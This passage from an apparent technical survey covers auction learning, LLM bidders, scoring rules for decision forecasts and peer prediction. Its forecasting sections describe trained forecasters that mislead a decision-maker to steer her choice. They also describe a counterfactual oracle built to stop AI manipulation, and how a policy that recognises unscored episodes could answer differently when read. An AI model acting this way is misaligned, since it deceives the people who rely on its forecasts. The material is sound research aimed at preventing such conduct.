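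| r | Runner-up's final share of truthful bids | Average price (0.5 if truthful) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 0.26 |
| 1 | 65% | 0.32 |
| 4 | 88% | 0.44 |
| 10 | 98% | 0.49 |
| 20 | 99.95% | 0.50 |

The switch can take a long time to matter. Suppose the winner's rate is T^(−0.5) and the runner-up's is T^(−0.4), where T is the number of auctions. The ratio of the runner-up's rate to the winner's grows without limit, so the theorem implies that bidding eventually becomes truthful, but after a million auctions the ratio is still only about 4.

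A designer also can't easily make the runner-up learn faster, because which agent is the runner-up depends on the agents' values, which the auctioneer does not know. Aggarwal and colleagues note that if the learning rates are fixed before the two values are drawn from the same distribution, the runner-up fails to become truthful with probability at least one half.

Sellers often set a reserve price, the minimum that any winner must pay. A second-price auction with the right reserve earns as much as any auction can when bidders are rational and their values come from the same well-behaved distribution. Aggarwal and colleagues prove that, at essentially any useful reserve price, learning bidders with uniformly distributed values pay less than truthful bidders would, and that the shortfall does not vanish as the number of auctions grows.

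A rough calculation suggests that a reserve price can prevent most of the revenue loss from low bids. Suppose two bidders' values are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the runner-up bids uniformly at random between zero and its value. Without a reserve price, average revenue falls from 0.333 under truthful bidding to 0.167. With a reserve of 0.5, it falls only from 0.417 to about 0.382. The reserve limits the loss when the runner-up bids very low, but the seller still earns less than under truthful bidding whenever both values exceed 0.5. Learned bids tend towards the top of the range, so actual losses would be somewhat smaller. Adding a little randomness to the auction can recover nearly all of the revenue, but it has drawbacks that a later section examines.

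### When learning does reach the truth

*Convergence Analysis of No-Regret Bidding Algorithms in Repeated Auctions* reaches the opposite conclusion under different assumptions. Each bidder gets a new random value before every auction and learns a separate policy for each possible value. All bidders also begin with a pure exploration phase, in which they bid at random.

The proof shows that truthful bidding builds up a lead over other bids during exploration, because random rivals sometimes bid just above or just below any given value. After exploration, the lead keeps growing because rivals are mostly truthful. Their bids change from round to round as their values do, so a bidder who deviates from truthful bidding continues to do worse.

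The theorem requires every possible value to have probability at least τ of being the highest among a bidder's rivals. With n bidders and values in steps of 1/H, a false bid during exploration reduces the bidder's payoff by at least 1/H with probability at least τ/n. For two bidders with ten equally likely values, that is an average loss of at least 0.005 per round. After exploration, the guaranteed loss is half as large, but it doesn't shrink over time.

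In the same example, the theorem's fixed allowance for failure falls below 1% only after an exploration phase of about 7.7 million rounds of random bidding. In experiments, agents converged much faster than the theory predicts. Simple learners that kept bidding at random at least 5% of the time learned to bid truthfully except when bidding at random, and so did agents using deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates the value of each bid.

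Kolumbus and Nisan attribute the contrast with their own result to the exploration phase, while Aggarwal and colleagues emphasize the changing values. Either can be enough to produce truthful bidding in the two-bid auction. Suppose η is 0.01 and both agents start by bidding at random. During this phase, a truthful bid earns the low-value agent 0.125 more per round on average, so after 5,000 rounds the odds of a truthful bid are e^6.25, or about 520 to 1. The later tie preserves those odds. After only 100 rounds of exploration, they would be just 1.13 to 1. An exploration phase must therefore last many times 1/η rounds to have much effect.

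Suppose there is no exploration phase, but the high-value agent's value drops in 1% of auctions, and it bids 0.25 in those auctions. Bidding truthfully then earns the low-value agent an average of 0.0025 more per auction, and this advantage never disappears. With η = 0.01, the low-value agent goes from bidding truthfully 65% of the time to 99% in about 160,000 auctions.

### How variation in rival bids creates a strict incentive

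These examples follow from a general formula. If a bidder with value v bids a lower amount r, and B is the highest rival bid, the average loss compared with truthful bidding is

the average of (v − B) when r < B < v, counting all other cases as zero.

Underbidding is therefore strictly worse on average whenever some rival bids fall between the false bid and the true value. Variation in rival bids outside that range doesn't affect the difference in payoff. The table shows the loss for a bidder with value 0.5 who bids 0.3, and how long multiplicative weights with η = 0.01 takes to raise the odds of bidding 0.5 rather than 0.3 a hundredfold.

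| Highest rival bid | Average loss per auction | Auctions needed |
|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 0 | Never happens |
| Anywhere from 0.6 to 1 | 0 | Never happens |
| Anywhere from 0 to 1 | 0.02 | 23,000 |
| Anywhere from 0 to 1 in 1% of auctions, otherwise 1 | 0.0002 | 2.3 million |

Similarly, overbidding costs money only when a rival bids between the true value and the higher false bid. No rival in Kolumbus and Nisan's auction ever bids between 0.5 and 1, so the high-value agent never settles on a bid of exactly 1.

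Aggarwal and colleagues argue that agents learn to bid truthfully when the ranking of the bidders changes often enough, but not when it is stable. According to the formula, a weak incentive acts like a strict one if rivals keep bidding in the range where an untruthful bid changes the agent's payoff, so that the accumulated advantage of truthful bidding, multiplied by the learning rate, grows without limit. A designer who wants to know whether a second-price auction will train agents to be truthful should therefore check how often the losing bidder comes close to winning.

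Real advertising auctions probably lie between these models. Kolumbus and Nisan expect smaller losses when many advertisers with varying values take part, but say it is far from clear that the loss would be small.

### What the Q-learning results show

Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, found that two Q-learning agents converged to the highest available bid in second-price auctions. Each agent had a value of 1 and chose among 19 bids from 0.05 to 0.95. The result held across 1,000 runs of a million auctions each. In first-price auctions, where the winner pays its own bid, revenue averaged only 0.24.

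This result is encouraging for second-price auctions, but it does not test weak incentives. The researchers deliberately capped bids just below the agents' value of 1 to remove a tie in payoffs. When both agents bid 0.95, each wins half the time and earns 0.025 on average. An agent that drops to 0.90 always loses the auction and earns nothing, so it does strictly better by staying at 0.95. With a top bid of 1, both agents would earn zero at the equilibrium, and neither would earn less by lowering its bid.

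Equal values also give a losing agent more opportunity to profit by raising its bid. In the Q-learning experiment, an agent that keeps losing to a rival's bid of 0.6 can profit by matching or exceeding that bid, whereas in Kolumbus and Nisan's auction, the low-value agent cannot win profitably once its rival bids above 0.5.

Exploration might not solve the problem for Q-learning agents with unequal values. In the main experiment, each agent initially explored in 2.5% of auctions, and this rate decayed exponentially, so each agent makes only about 125 random bids no matter how long the run lasts. The agents also started with unrealistically high estimates for every bid, which made them try many bids early on. But both sources of low bids fade, as they do under multiplicative weights. Exploration at a constant rate would keep giving the losing agent a reason to bid truthfully.

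Another experiment shows how much the choice among bids with similar estimated values matters. Banchio and Skrzypacz changed the exploration rule so that agents sometimes chose the lowest bid whose estimated value was close to the highest. Bids then tended to settle below the equilibrium in second-price auctions as well, even though the equilibrium was strict.

### Why first-price auctions behave differently

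A first-price auction is not truthful, because a bidder who bids its full value can never make a profit. Yet Kolumbus and Nisan find that it gives users a better reason than a second-price auction does to tell their own agents their true values.

In a first-price auction, the winner's payoff depends on its own bid. If the low-value agent bids at most 0.5, the high-value agent earns 0.49 by bidding 0.51 and only 0.2 by bidding 0.8, so it lowers its bids towards 0.5. If it goes below that, the low-value agent can profitably outbid it. The agents therefore keep competing near the low-value agent's true value, whereas in the second-price auction the high-value agent has no reason to lower a high bid.

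Kolumbus and Nisan prove that if two mean-based learners converge in a first-price auction, the high-value agent wins and pays about 0.5. Mean-based learners, which include multiplicative weights, rarely choose an action whose total past payoff is far below another's. For users, the outcome is like that of a second-price auction with truthful bids, so they gain almost nothing in the long run by misreporting their values.

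The no-regret property alone does not guarantee that agents will bid up to their values. For example, suppose two agents with a value of 1 in a first-price auction always bid the same amount, splitting their time equally among bids of 0, 0.46, 0.64 and 0.73. Each earns about 0.271 per auction, while the best fixed bid would earn about 0.27, so neither has any regret. Yet the average price is only about 0.46. Mean-based learners cannot converge to this pattern, but some other no-regret learners can.

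The Q-learning agents that paid only 0.24 on average were not mean-based in this sense. They updated only the estimate for the bid they had just made, so the estimate for an old low bid could stay high, and they could return to that bid even though it would now lose. When Banchio and Skrzypacz showed the agents the rival's bid and let them update every estimate after each auction, first-price bids rose close to the competitive level. A designer choosing between the formats therefore needs to know how the agents learn as well as which bids the rules reward.

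The advantage of first-price rules may also disappear in more complicated auctions. Kolumbus and Nisan simulated a generalized first-price auction with two ad slots and two users who both valued a click at 1. The seller received 31% of the total value when users reported truthfully to their agents. Both users had an incentive to misreport, and when each did so optimally, the seller's share fell to 11%.

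### Language models as bidders

Language models can bid without training on the auction. Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, gave five models the rules of an auction, a private value between 0 and 49, and an instruction to maximize expected profit. In each second-price auction, three copies of the same model bid against one another. The table shows each model's average distance from truthful bidding, as a percentage of the average truthful bid, and the usual direction of its errors, ignoring bids within 2% of the truthful bid.

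| Model | Average distance from truthful bidding | Direction of errors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.7% | 81% too low |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 9.7% | About two thirds too high |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.0% | All too low |
| Llama-3-8B | 54.9% | 94% too low |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.2% | Only one error |

Most of the models that erred bid below their value, as the low-value agent did in Kolumbus and Nisan's auction, but the cause must be different. Each model bid only once, so it had no earlier auctions to learn from, and its rivals' values varied enough that underbidding was strictly worse on average than bidding truthfully.

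Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, traced many of the models' errors to first-price auction reasoning. When asked for a short plan before each bid, the models most often planned to bid a little below their true value to keep a profit margin, which makes sense only for a bidder who pays its own bid. GPT-4o bid between 82% and 88% of its value on average, whether the winner paid the highest, second-highest or third-highest bid. Habits from before the task shaped these bids, as they do in policy-gradient training, although here no reward from the auctions had yet changed those habits.

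Feedback from a few auctions would do little to correct a habit of underbidding. Suppose a bidder with a value of 30 bids 27 against two truthful rivals whose values are spread evenly from 0 to 49. Underbidding lowers its expected profit from about 3.75 to 3.64, a difference that is hard to detect because profit varies so much between auctions. Shah and colleagues let models see the results of earlier auctions and found no meaningful learning.

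The information bidders receive can also affect how truthfully they bid. In *InfoBid* (2025), language models bid exactly their estimated values when they had full information. They tended to underbid when the auctioneer grouped high-value bidders together and told them only their relative position. Also telling them the group's average value brought their bids closer to truthful ones, although none of this information changes the best strategy in a second-price auction.

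Zhu and colleagues also tested a prompt explaining that a bid determines whether the bidder wins, not how much the bidder pays. Across four older models, the average error fell from $3.20 to $1.95, although this effect narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for all 20 prompts in the study. Replacing the sealed bid with a rising price, where the model only had to decide whether to stay in, brought average bids closer to truthful bids for all four models.

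Newer models hardly needed this help. GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had an average error of $0.03 under the standard rules, and many of their plans included a correct argument for bidding truthfully. But when Zhu and colleagues described the payment as a "price to win" set by the other bids, Claude Sonnet 5's average error rose from zero to $8.70, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from $0.12 to $2.24. Claude Sonnet 5 often derived the best strategy for a first-price auction instead. The two GPT-5 models continued to bid truthfully.

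## Forecasts about actions that are never taken

Suppose a decision-maker asks a forecaster what each available action would lead to, then takes the action with the most attractive forecast. She can check the forecast for that action, but she never learns whether the others were right, because those forecasts have no result. A losing bidder in a second-price auction, by contrast, sees the result of its bid after every round, even if the result is always zero.

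In 1999, Robin Hanson proposed the decision market, a mechanism based on such forecasts. In an ordinary prediction market, traders take turns revising a public forecast, and each trader's payment depends on how much the revision improves the forecast's score. A decision market opens one prediction market per action and cancels the markets for the actions the decision-maker doesn't take.

### Why a forecaster talks down the better action

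Othman and Sandholm showed in 2010 that this arrangement can reward lying. In their example, action A succeeds with probability 0.5 and action B with probability 0.25. The decision-maker takes whichever action has the higher forecast and pays the forecaster by the logarithmic score, written here so that higher is better.

| Forecast for A | Forecast for B | Action taken | Expected log score |
|---|---|---|---|
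| 0.5 (honest) | 0.25 (honest) | A | −0.693 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 (honest) | B | −0.562 |

The logarithmic score is strictly proper when the forecast can't influence which event the decision-maker observes. But even an honest forecaster scores worse on average on a coin flip than on something more predictable. If action A has a 0.5 chance of success, the forecaster can improve its expected score by reporting 0.2 for A, which steers the decision-maker to a more predictable action that is half as likely to succeed. Because she never takes A, she never sees evidence that 0.2 was wrong.

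Hudson gives a medical version. Some patients have a 90% risk of dying without extra care and a 20% risk with it. If the forecaster reports both numbers honestly, the hospital provides the care, and the expected log score is −0.500. If the forecaster claims that care would raise the risk above 90%, the hospital withholds it, and the expected score rises to −0.325.

In both cases the forecaster has a strict incentive to mislead, which is worse for the decision-maker than a tie. Othman and Sandholm looked for a quasi-strictly proper scoring rule, under which honesty is strictly best for the chosen action and at least as good as lying for the others. They proved that no symmetric rule has this property with a single forecaster if the decision-maker always takes the action with the best forecast. A symmetric rule treats all outcomes alike, so the designer doesn't have to specify which outcomes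 she prefers.

No payment rule can also make honesty strictly best for forecasts about the other actions. Suppose two forecasters both believe that A would succeed with probability 0.5, but one believes 0.25 for B and the other 0.1. Either honest report leads to A being chosen. Since the forecasters agree about A, they expect the same payment from any report that leads to A. If the first forecaster expected a higher payment for reporting 0.25 for B than for reporting 0.1, the second would too, and would lie.

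### Repairs with a single forecaster

One way to remove the incentive to mislead is to give up symmetry and reward the forecaster for good results. In the example, if the reward for success is 1, an honest forecaster earns 0.5 on average, while one that steers the decision-maker to B earns only 0.25. But a forecaster that reports 0.9 and 0.1 also earns 0.5, because only the ranking of the actions matters.

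Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, add a strictly proper score that is too small to outweigh the difference in value between the actions. For example, the decision-maker could add 0.2 × (1 − Brier penalty) to the payment for success:

| Forecast for A | Forecast for B | Average payment |
|---|---|---|
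| 0.5 (honest) | 0.25 (honest) | 0.65 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 (honest) | 0.62 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 (honest) | 0.41 |
| 0.5 (honest) | 0.01 | 0.65 |
| 0.5 (honest) | 0.49 | 0.65 |

Honesty about A is now strictly best, but every forecast for B below 0.5 earns the same. The decision-maker also has to know the minimum gap between the actions and how much she values each outcome.

Boeken and colleagues propose another repair that doesn't depend on the decision-maker's preferences. They use repeated outcomes to estimate the part of the Brier penalty that comes from the event's own uncertainty and subtract it, so an honest forecaster expects a penalty of zero whichever action the decision-maker takes. However, a forecaster who says 0.2 for A and 0.25 for B also expects zero, because the decision-maker takes B and the forecast for B is correct. The repair removes the strict incentive to mislead but leaves the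 forecaster indifferent between honest and misleading forecasts, and a misleading one can still halve the decision-maker's chance of success.

A learner can settle on the inaccurate one of these tied forecasts even if it has no incentive to influence the decision. Suppose it starts with forecasts of 0.2 for A and 0.25 for B, and corrects each forecast only when it sees that action's outcome. The decision-maker takes B every time, so the forecast for B stays accurate while the forecast for A stays at 0.2 however long training continues.

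### Competition between forecasters

Hudson avoids the impossibility result by using at least two forecasters. Each forecaster's payment is its own score for the chosen action minus the average score of the others, so the payments add up to zero. If the decision-maker takes a more predictable action, honest forecasters' scores all rise together and their payments don't change. In the simplest version, the decision-maker also follows an "optimistic" rule, judging each action by the most favourable forecast it receives.

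Suppose two forecasters know the true probabilities, but both say 0.2 for A and 0.25 for B. The decision-maker takes B, and both forecasters earn zero. If one forecaster switches to the true probability of 0.5 for A, the decision-maker takes A instead. The honest forecaster's expected log score is then −0.693 and the other's is −0.916, so the honest one gains 0.223 and the other loses 0.223.

The general proof starts from the fact that an honest forecaster never expects a negative payment, because no forecast scores better on average than the truth. Since payments add up to zero, every forecaster must expect exactly zero in equilibrium. If someone overrates an action so much that it looks better than the best action really is, the decision-maker takes an overrated action. Another forecaster can then earn a positive payment by being honest about that action, because the optimistic rule still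 follows the inflated forecast. If someone instead underrates the best action, another forecaster can forecast it honestly, get it chosen and earn a positive payment. Neither situation can be an equilibrium, so in equilibrium the decision-maker takes the best action and every forecaster is honest about it.

The forecasts for the other actions don't enter the payments, so the mechanism is only quasi-strictly proper. Hudson also proves that a symmetric scoring rule must have this zero-sum form to be quasi-strictly proper, and concludes that such incentives are unlikely to arise by accident.

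The theorem assumes that all forecasters have the same information, but separately trained models may not. Suppose one forecaster knows the true probabilities, 0.5 for action A and 0.25 for action B, while its rival knows nothing and says 0.5 for both. The decision-maker uses the average forecast, which Hudson proves works for two equally informed forecasters. If the informed forecaster is honest, she takes A, and both forecasters score −0.693 on average. If it instead says 0.2 for A, the averages are 0.35 for A and 0.375 for B, so she takes B. The informed forecaster then beats its rival by 0.131 on average, so it again has a strict incentive to mislead.

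Learning in small steps causes a different problem. When both forecasters forecast 0.2 for A and 0.25 for B, one of them can gain by correcting its forecast for A, but only if the correction is large enough to change the decision. Raising the forecast to 0.24 earns nothing, while raising it just above 0.25 earns about 0.08. A forecaster that compares every possible report will find this gain, but a learner that tries only small changes will find that they make no difference to its payoff. The proof therefore shows that the bad outcome is not an equilibrium, but it does not show that training will move away from it.

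### How large a lie can survive

Competition places some limit on lies about untaken actions, because if the forecast for an action is very inaccurate, a rival can profit by getting that action chosen.

Suppose both forecasters are honest about A, but the first forecasts 0.05 for B when the true probability is 0.25. The rival can make the decision-maker choose B by forecasting slightly more than 0.5 for it. The rival's expected log score is then about −0.693 and the first forecaster's is −0.787, so the rival gains by exaggerating. If the first forecaster had said 0.1, its expected score would have been −0.655, and the rival would have lost by exaggerating. The break-even forecast is about 0.08, so any forecast for B between 0.08 and 0.5 can be part of an equilibrium.

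The limit depends on the scoring rule, as Hudson notes. Under the logarithmic score, a forecast of zero for something that can happen has an infinitely bad expected score. Under the Brier score, a forecast of zero for B is off by 0.25, no more than a rival's exaggerated forecast of 0.5. The rival therefore gains nothing by exaggerating, and every forecast for B from 0 to 0.5 can survive.

Even under the logarithmic score, a learned forecaster may exceed the limit. A rational forecaster avoids extreme lies because it anticipates the rival's response, but a learner has to experience that response, which happens only if a rival exaggerates B's chances during training. If the rivals are always honest, the decision-maker never takes B, so the learner is never penalized for a forecast of 0.01.

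### Testing every disagreement

Hudson also describes a disagreement-seeking rule, which makes honesty strictly best for every action. The decision-maker takes an action on which the forecasts differ, if there is one, and otherwise takes the action with the best forecast.

If only one forecaster lies about an action, that action then gets tested. If one forecaster says 0.2 for B and the other honestly says 0.25, the decision-maker takes B, and the liar loses about 0.007 on average. If both say 0.2, either can gain by moving towards the truth, because even a small change creates a disagreement, which gets B tested. In the only equilibrium, all forecasters are honest about every action, so they agree and the decision-maker takes the best action.

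This would suit a gradual learner well, but the rule fails when forecasts contain small errors. Two well-trained networks might give 0.500 and 0.501 for A, 0.250 and 0.252 for B, and 0.010 and 0.011 for a third action, C, that almost always ends in disaster. The networks disagree about all three actions, so the rule allows the decision-maker to take any of them, including C. Under the optimistic rule, errors of this size would at worst lead to an action almost as good as the best one.

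If the decision-maker ignored differences below some tolerance, such as 0.01, a lie that kept the forecasts within that tolerance would go untested, so small lies would again carry no penalty.

### What the toy experiment tests

Hudson tested zero-sum training in a small simulation with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly initialized neural network set the true probabilities. A second network learned to forecast the outcome of each action. The training algorithm accounted for how changing a forecast would affect the decision-maker's choice, so the forecasting network could learn to steer that choice.

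With ordinary scoring, the forecaster became very accurate about the actions the decision maker tended to choose, but its average accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply. The decision maker's utility stopped improving early. With zero-sum scoring, both kinds of accuracy kept rising, and so did her utility.

In a second experiment, Hudson tried to correct a network that had already learned to steer. One form of zero-sum training, which compared the network with an identical copy of itself, worked about as well as removing the incentive to steer. Another form used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, to produce two slightly different forecasts from the same model. This reduced steering faster and further than removing the incentive. Hudson suggests that small differences between forecasts help because the more accurate forecaster gains when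 the decision-maker chooses the action the two forecasters disagree about.

These results are good evidence that competition removes the strict incentive to steer, at least in a simple environment. They provide much less evidence about ties, because the decision-maker chose by softmax over expected utilities, which gives every action some probability. For example, if the expected utilities of the eight actions all lay between 0 and 1, even the worst action would have a probability of at least about 5%. Every forecast would then affect the expected score, and honesty would be strictly better for each one.

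One robustness check comes closer to testing the tie. The decision-maker chose only among actions with above-median expected utility, and Hudson reports no major change in the results. But the excluded actions varied with the situation and the forecasts, so the forecast for an action excluded in one case could be scored in another. The network also used the same parameters for all actions and situations, so what it learned from scored forecasts could improve unscored ones. The check suggests that generalization can keep unscored forecasts accurate when similar forecasts are scored. A stronger test would exclude the same actions throughout training and then measure forecast accuracy for those actions separately.

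### Randomizing over all actions or some of them

For a learner, remedies such as random choice, proxy outcomes and zero-sum scores differ in which forecasts they leave unscored. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026), however, describes them as interchangeable ways to obtain an outcome that advice can't influence.

The oldest of these remedies is to give every action some chance of being taken. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) builds on their 2011 work and proves that a decision market can make honesty strictly optimal for every forecast only if every action has a positive probability. The probabilities can be tiny, so the decision-maker can still take her preferred action almost always.

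Randomizing is not enough by itself, because forecasts can still influence the probabilities. The decision-maker also has to divide each score by the probability of the action she took. An action with probability R then contributes R × (score/R) to the expected total, which is just the score. The forecaster expects the same total as if she had tested every action once. Suppose she takes the action with the higher forecast 90% of the time and the other 10% of the time:

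| Decision rule and scoring | Expected score, honest | Expected score, saying 0.2 for A |
|---|---|---|
| Always the higher forecast | −0.693 | −0.562 |
| 90% and 10%, ordinary score | −0.680 | −0.598 |
| 90% and 10%, score divided by probability | −1.255 | −1.479 |

Honesty has the higher expected score only in the last row. Chen, Kash and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question per exam. Students will prepare equally for all questions if any of them might be graded and the rarely graded ones count for more.

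But dividing by a small probability makes learning slow. If the decision-maker takes B 1% of the time, misstating its chance of success by 0.1 still adds 0.01 to the average Brier penalty per decision. However, B's contribution to the penalty is zero in 99% of decisions and very large in the rest, with a standard deviation of about 2.9. A learner that receives only its total score needs about 82,000 decisions before the standard error from B's contribution falls to 0.01. The learner would need about 470 if the decision-maker always took B.

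The decision maker may also be unable to accept any chance of a terrible action. Hudson shows that when forecasters compete, she can randomize among acceptable actions only. With zero-sum scoring, an optimistic decision rule and some conditions on how she randomizes, forecasters are honest in equilibrium about every action that has a positive probability, and she gives each action the same probability she would have if she had known the truth.

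For example, suppose she excludes any action whose best forecast is below 0.1, and she takes B, which has a true chance of 0.25, in 5% of cases. A forecaster who says 0.05 for B can't get it excluded, because the rival's honest forecast keeps it above the threshold. That forecaster loses 0.225 on average when she takes B, or about 0.011 per decision overall. But if C has a true chance of 0.01, both forecasters can give it any number below 0.1 without penalty.

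That last tie is mostly harmless. One of Hudson's conditions is that changing the forecast for an excluded action doesn't affect the rest of the decision if the action stays excluded. This resembles non-bossiness, since a lie that doesn't reduce the forecaster's reward also leaves the decision unchanged. The tie matters more if someone uses the forecasts for another purpose. Hudson's example is a developer who trains a model on the predicted results of many actions, including some that nobody takes.

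A decision-maker who doesn't want to randomize can ask for forecasts of a proxy that she can observe for every action, including those she doesn't take. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) proposes scoring these forecasts, so that the scores don't depend on the decision. A company choosing between two products could ask how a test group will rate each one, score both forecasts and then launch the better-rated product. The forecaster has a strict incentive to predict the ratings correctly, but the company still has to judge how well the ratings predict sales.

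### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

In the designs above, the forecaster can predict which forecasts the decision-maker is likely to check, but a counterfactual oracle cannot predict which of its answers will be scored. Armstrong and O'Rourke designed it in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017) to stop a question-answering AI system from manipulating its users. In a small, random share of episodes, called erasures, nobody reads the answer, and an automated system later scores it against what happened. In all other episodes, people read the answer and the oracle's reward is zero.

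Since the answer can't influence anyone in the scored episodes, the oracle does best under a strictly proper score by honestly forecasting what will happen if nobody reads its answer. In the other episodes, every answer earns zero, so lying scores the same as honesty. But the oracle must answer before it can know which kind of episode it is in, so it must give the same answer in both, and the incentive from the scored episodes also applies to the unscored ones.

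Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people read a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of its original value plus 60% of the prediction. The network learned only from episodes in which its prediction was erased unread, and its error in those episodes fell to zero. Its predictions were often wrong when people did read them. For a company that would earn 6 if no one read a prediction, the network learned to predict 6, but publishing this raised the profit to 7.8. A prediction of 10.5 would have come true, but training did not reward the network for making it.

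To use this design for decisions, someone still has to act during an erasure. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that asking whether a medical treatment works is useful only if doctors try the treatment when an erasure occurs. A decision-maker could pick an action at random in 1% of cases, without reading the forecasts, and score the forecast for that action. In the other 99%, she would follow the forecasts without scoring them. She wouldn't need to divide by probabilities that depend on the forecasts, because the forecasts don't influence which action she tests. But she would still have to give every action some chance of being picked, including the worst.

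Learning only from erasures also avoids the random drift that the other episodes would cause. If a developer included those episodes in policy-gradient training with a reward of zero, any nonzero baseline would push the policy in random directions.

The design fails if the policy can recognize an erasure. For example, scored questions might have a different format, or arrive only when the automated system is running. The policy could then learn to answer those questions honestly and give different answers to the questions people read, where the reward is always zero. A developer can check for this by training a separate classifier on the policy's inputs to distinguish the two kinds of episode. If the classifier succeeds, the policy might be able to distinguish them too.

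## Rewarding agreement between agents when no one can check the truth

The scoring rules in the last section all compare at least some forecasts with what happened, but many reports can't be checked this way. When students grade one another's essays, for example, nobody knows the correct grades unless the teachers mark the essays too. Peer prediction, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed in 2005, rewards each agent according to how its report relates to another agent's report on the same question. Its weakness is that one agent's incentive to be truthful depends on how truthful the other agent is.

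### Correlated agreement

Suppose Alice and Bob judge a series of essays as good (1) or bad (0). Each forms a private opinion of every essay, called a signal. Both think the essay is good 40% of the time, and both think it is bad 40% of the time. Only Alice thinks it is good 10% of the time, and only Bob thinks it is good the other 10%.

The simplest payment is 1 for agreeing and 0 for disagreeing. Truthful agents then earn 0.8 on average, but agents who call every essay good without reading it earn 1. In 2013, Dasgupta and Ghosh fixed this by also comparing reports on different essays. Feng, Yu and Chen (2022), in *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents*, study a version in which Alice's payment for essay t is

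1[her report on t = Bob's report on t] − 1[her report on t = Bob's report on t − 1],

where 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. This rule is known as correlated agreement. Truthful agents match on 80% of the same-essay comparisons and 50% of the others, so they earn 0.3 on average. Agents who call every essay good always match on both and earn nothing.

Let d be the probability that an agent reports 1 when its signal is 1, minus the probability that it reports 1 when its signal is 0. A truthful agent has d = 1, an agent that always flips its signal has d = −1, and an agent that ignores its signal has d = 0. The average payment is twice the covariance of the two reports, which works out as

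2 × d_Alice × d_Bob × (P₁₁P₀₀ − P₁₀P₀₁),

where P₁₀ is the probability that Alice's signal is 1 and Bob's is 0, and so on. In the example, the last factor is 0.16 − 0.01 = 0.15.

| Bob's strategy | Alice is truthful | Alice always flips | Alice always says 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 0.30 | −0.30 | 0 |
| Flips 40% of the time | 0.06 | −0.06 | 0 |
| Ignores his signal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always flips | −0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |

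If Bob is truthful, Alice does strictly best by telling the truth, and vice versa. Truthful reporting by both is therefore a strict equilibrium, and learners that start close enough to it converge to it.

If Bob ignores his signal, every strategy earns Alice zero on average, so telling the truth ties with all the others. If Alice is a policy-gradient learner without a baseline, her policy doesn't change when Bob calls every essay good, because each payment is exactly zero. If he instead tosses a coin for each essay, the payments are noisy and her policy drifts.

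### Determinant-based payments

Correlated agreement also rewards the wrong strategy when Bob flips his signals. *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks* (Kong, 2019) presents a payment rule under which no strategy pays more than reporting truthfully, whatever the other agent does.

The agents answer at least 2C similar questions, where C is the number of possible answers, so they answer at least four if the questions are yes-or-no. The mechanism splits the questions into two groups. For each group, it counts how often each pair of reports occurs and puts the counts in a C × C matrix. Alice's payment is the product of the two matrices' determinants. With two possible answers, 0 and 1, the determinant is the number of agreements on 1 times the number of agreements on 0, minus the product of the counts of the two kinds of disagreement.

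Because the two groups are independent, the expected payment is proportional to the square of a determinant:

(d_Alice)² × (d_Bob)² × (P₁₁P₀₀ − P₁₀P₀₁)².

Here d is the determinant of an agent's reporting matrix, which lists the probability of each report given each signal. Kong proves that distorting one agent's reports multiplies the determinant for the pair by that agent's d. Applying this to both agents and squaring gives the formula.

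Suppose Bob flips his signal with probability 0.4. His determinant is then 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and its square is 0.04, so Alice has 4% of the incentive she would have with a truthful Bob. With four questions and the signals in the example, her expected payment for truthfulness falls from 0.09 to 0.0036. Under correlated agreement, she would have 20% of the incentive. If Bob ignores his signal, she has no incentive under either mechanism.

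Kong calls this mechanism dominantly truthful, a term that combines a weak requirement and a strict one. The weak requirement is that telling the truth maximizes an agent's expected payment whatever the others do, though other strategies may tie with it. The strict requirement applies only if the agent believes that at least one informative peer is truthful. In that case, telling the truth must have a strictly higher expected payment than every strategy except a consistent relabelling of the answers. An agent that always flips its answers therefore earns exactly as much as a truthful one. A peer is informative if its signals are related closely enough to the agent's own that the determinant for the pair is not zero.

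Other definitions are even weaker. *More Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Finite Number of Tasks* (2021) requires the truth to be strictly better only than uninformative strategies, and only if the other agents are truthful. This condition is meant to exclude a mechanism that pays everyone the same amount. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, do not require strictness and acknowledge that a mechanism that always pays 1 would count as truthful under their definitions.

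They therefore also measure a mechanism's sensitivity, the rate at which the expected score rises with an agent's effort, divided by the score's standard deviation. A similar comparison matters for learners, so the table shows how many questions a truthful Alice must answer in the essay example before the standard error of her average payment is as small as her advantage over always saying 1.

| Bob's strategy | Correlated agreement | Determinant-based payment |
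|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 5 | 53 |
| Flips 40% of the time | 138 | About 20,000 |

Squaring also weakens the incentive for an agent whose own reports are almost random. If Alice raises her d from 0 to 0.1 while Bob is truthful, she gains 10% of the full payment under correlated agreement but only 1% under the determinant-based rule.

The determinant is attractive because a few questions give an unbiased estimate of its square, which is enough for an exact guarantee. *Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality* (2026) explains that Shannon mutual information, the standard measure of how much one variable reveals about another, would also reward truthful reports, but no fixed number of questions gives an unbiased estimate of it.

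### Which learners become truthful

The usual proofs for these mechanisms assume that each agent uses the same strategy on every question, but a learning agent does not. Feng and colleagues drop this assumption. In their model, two agents, Alice and Bob, each choose one of four strategies in every round: report the signal truthfully, flip it, say 1 regardless of the signal, or say 0 regardless of the signal.

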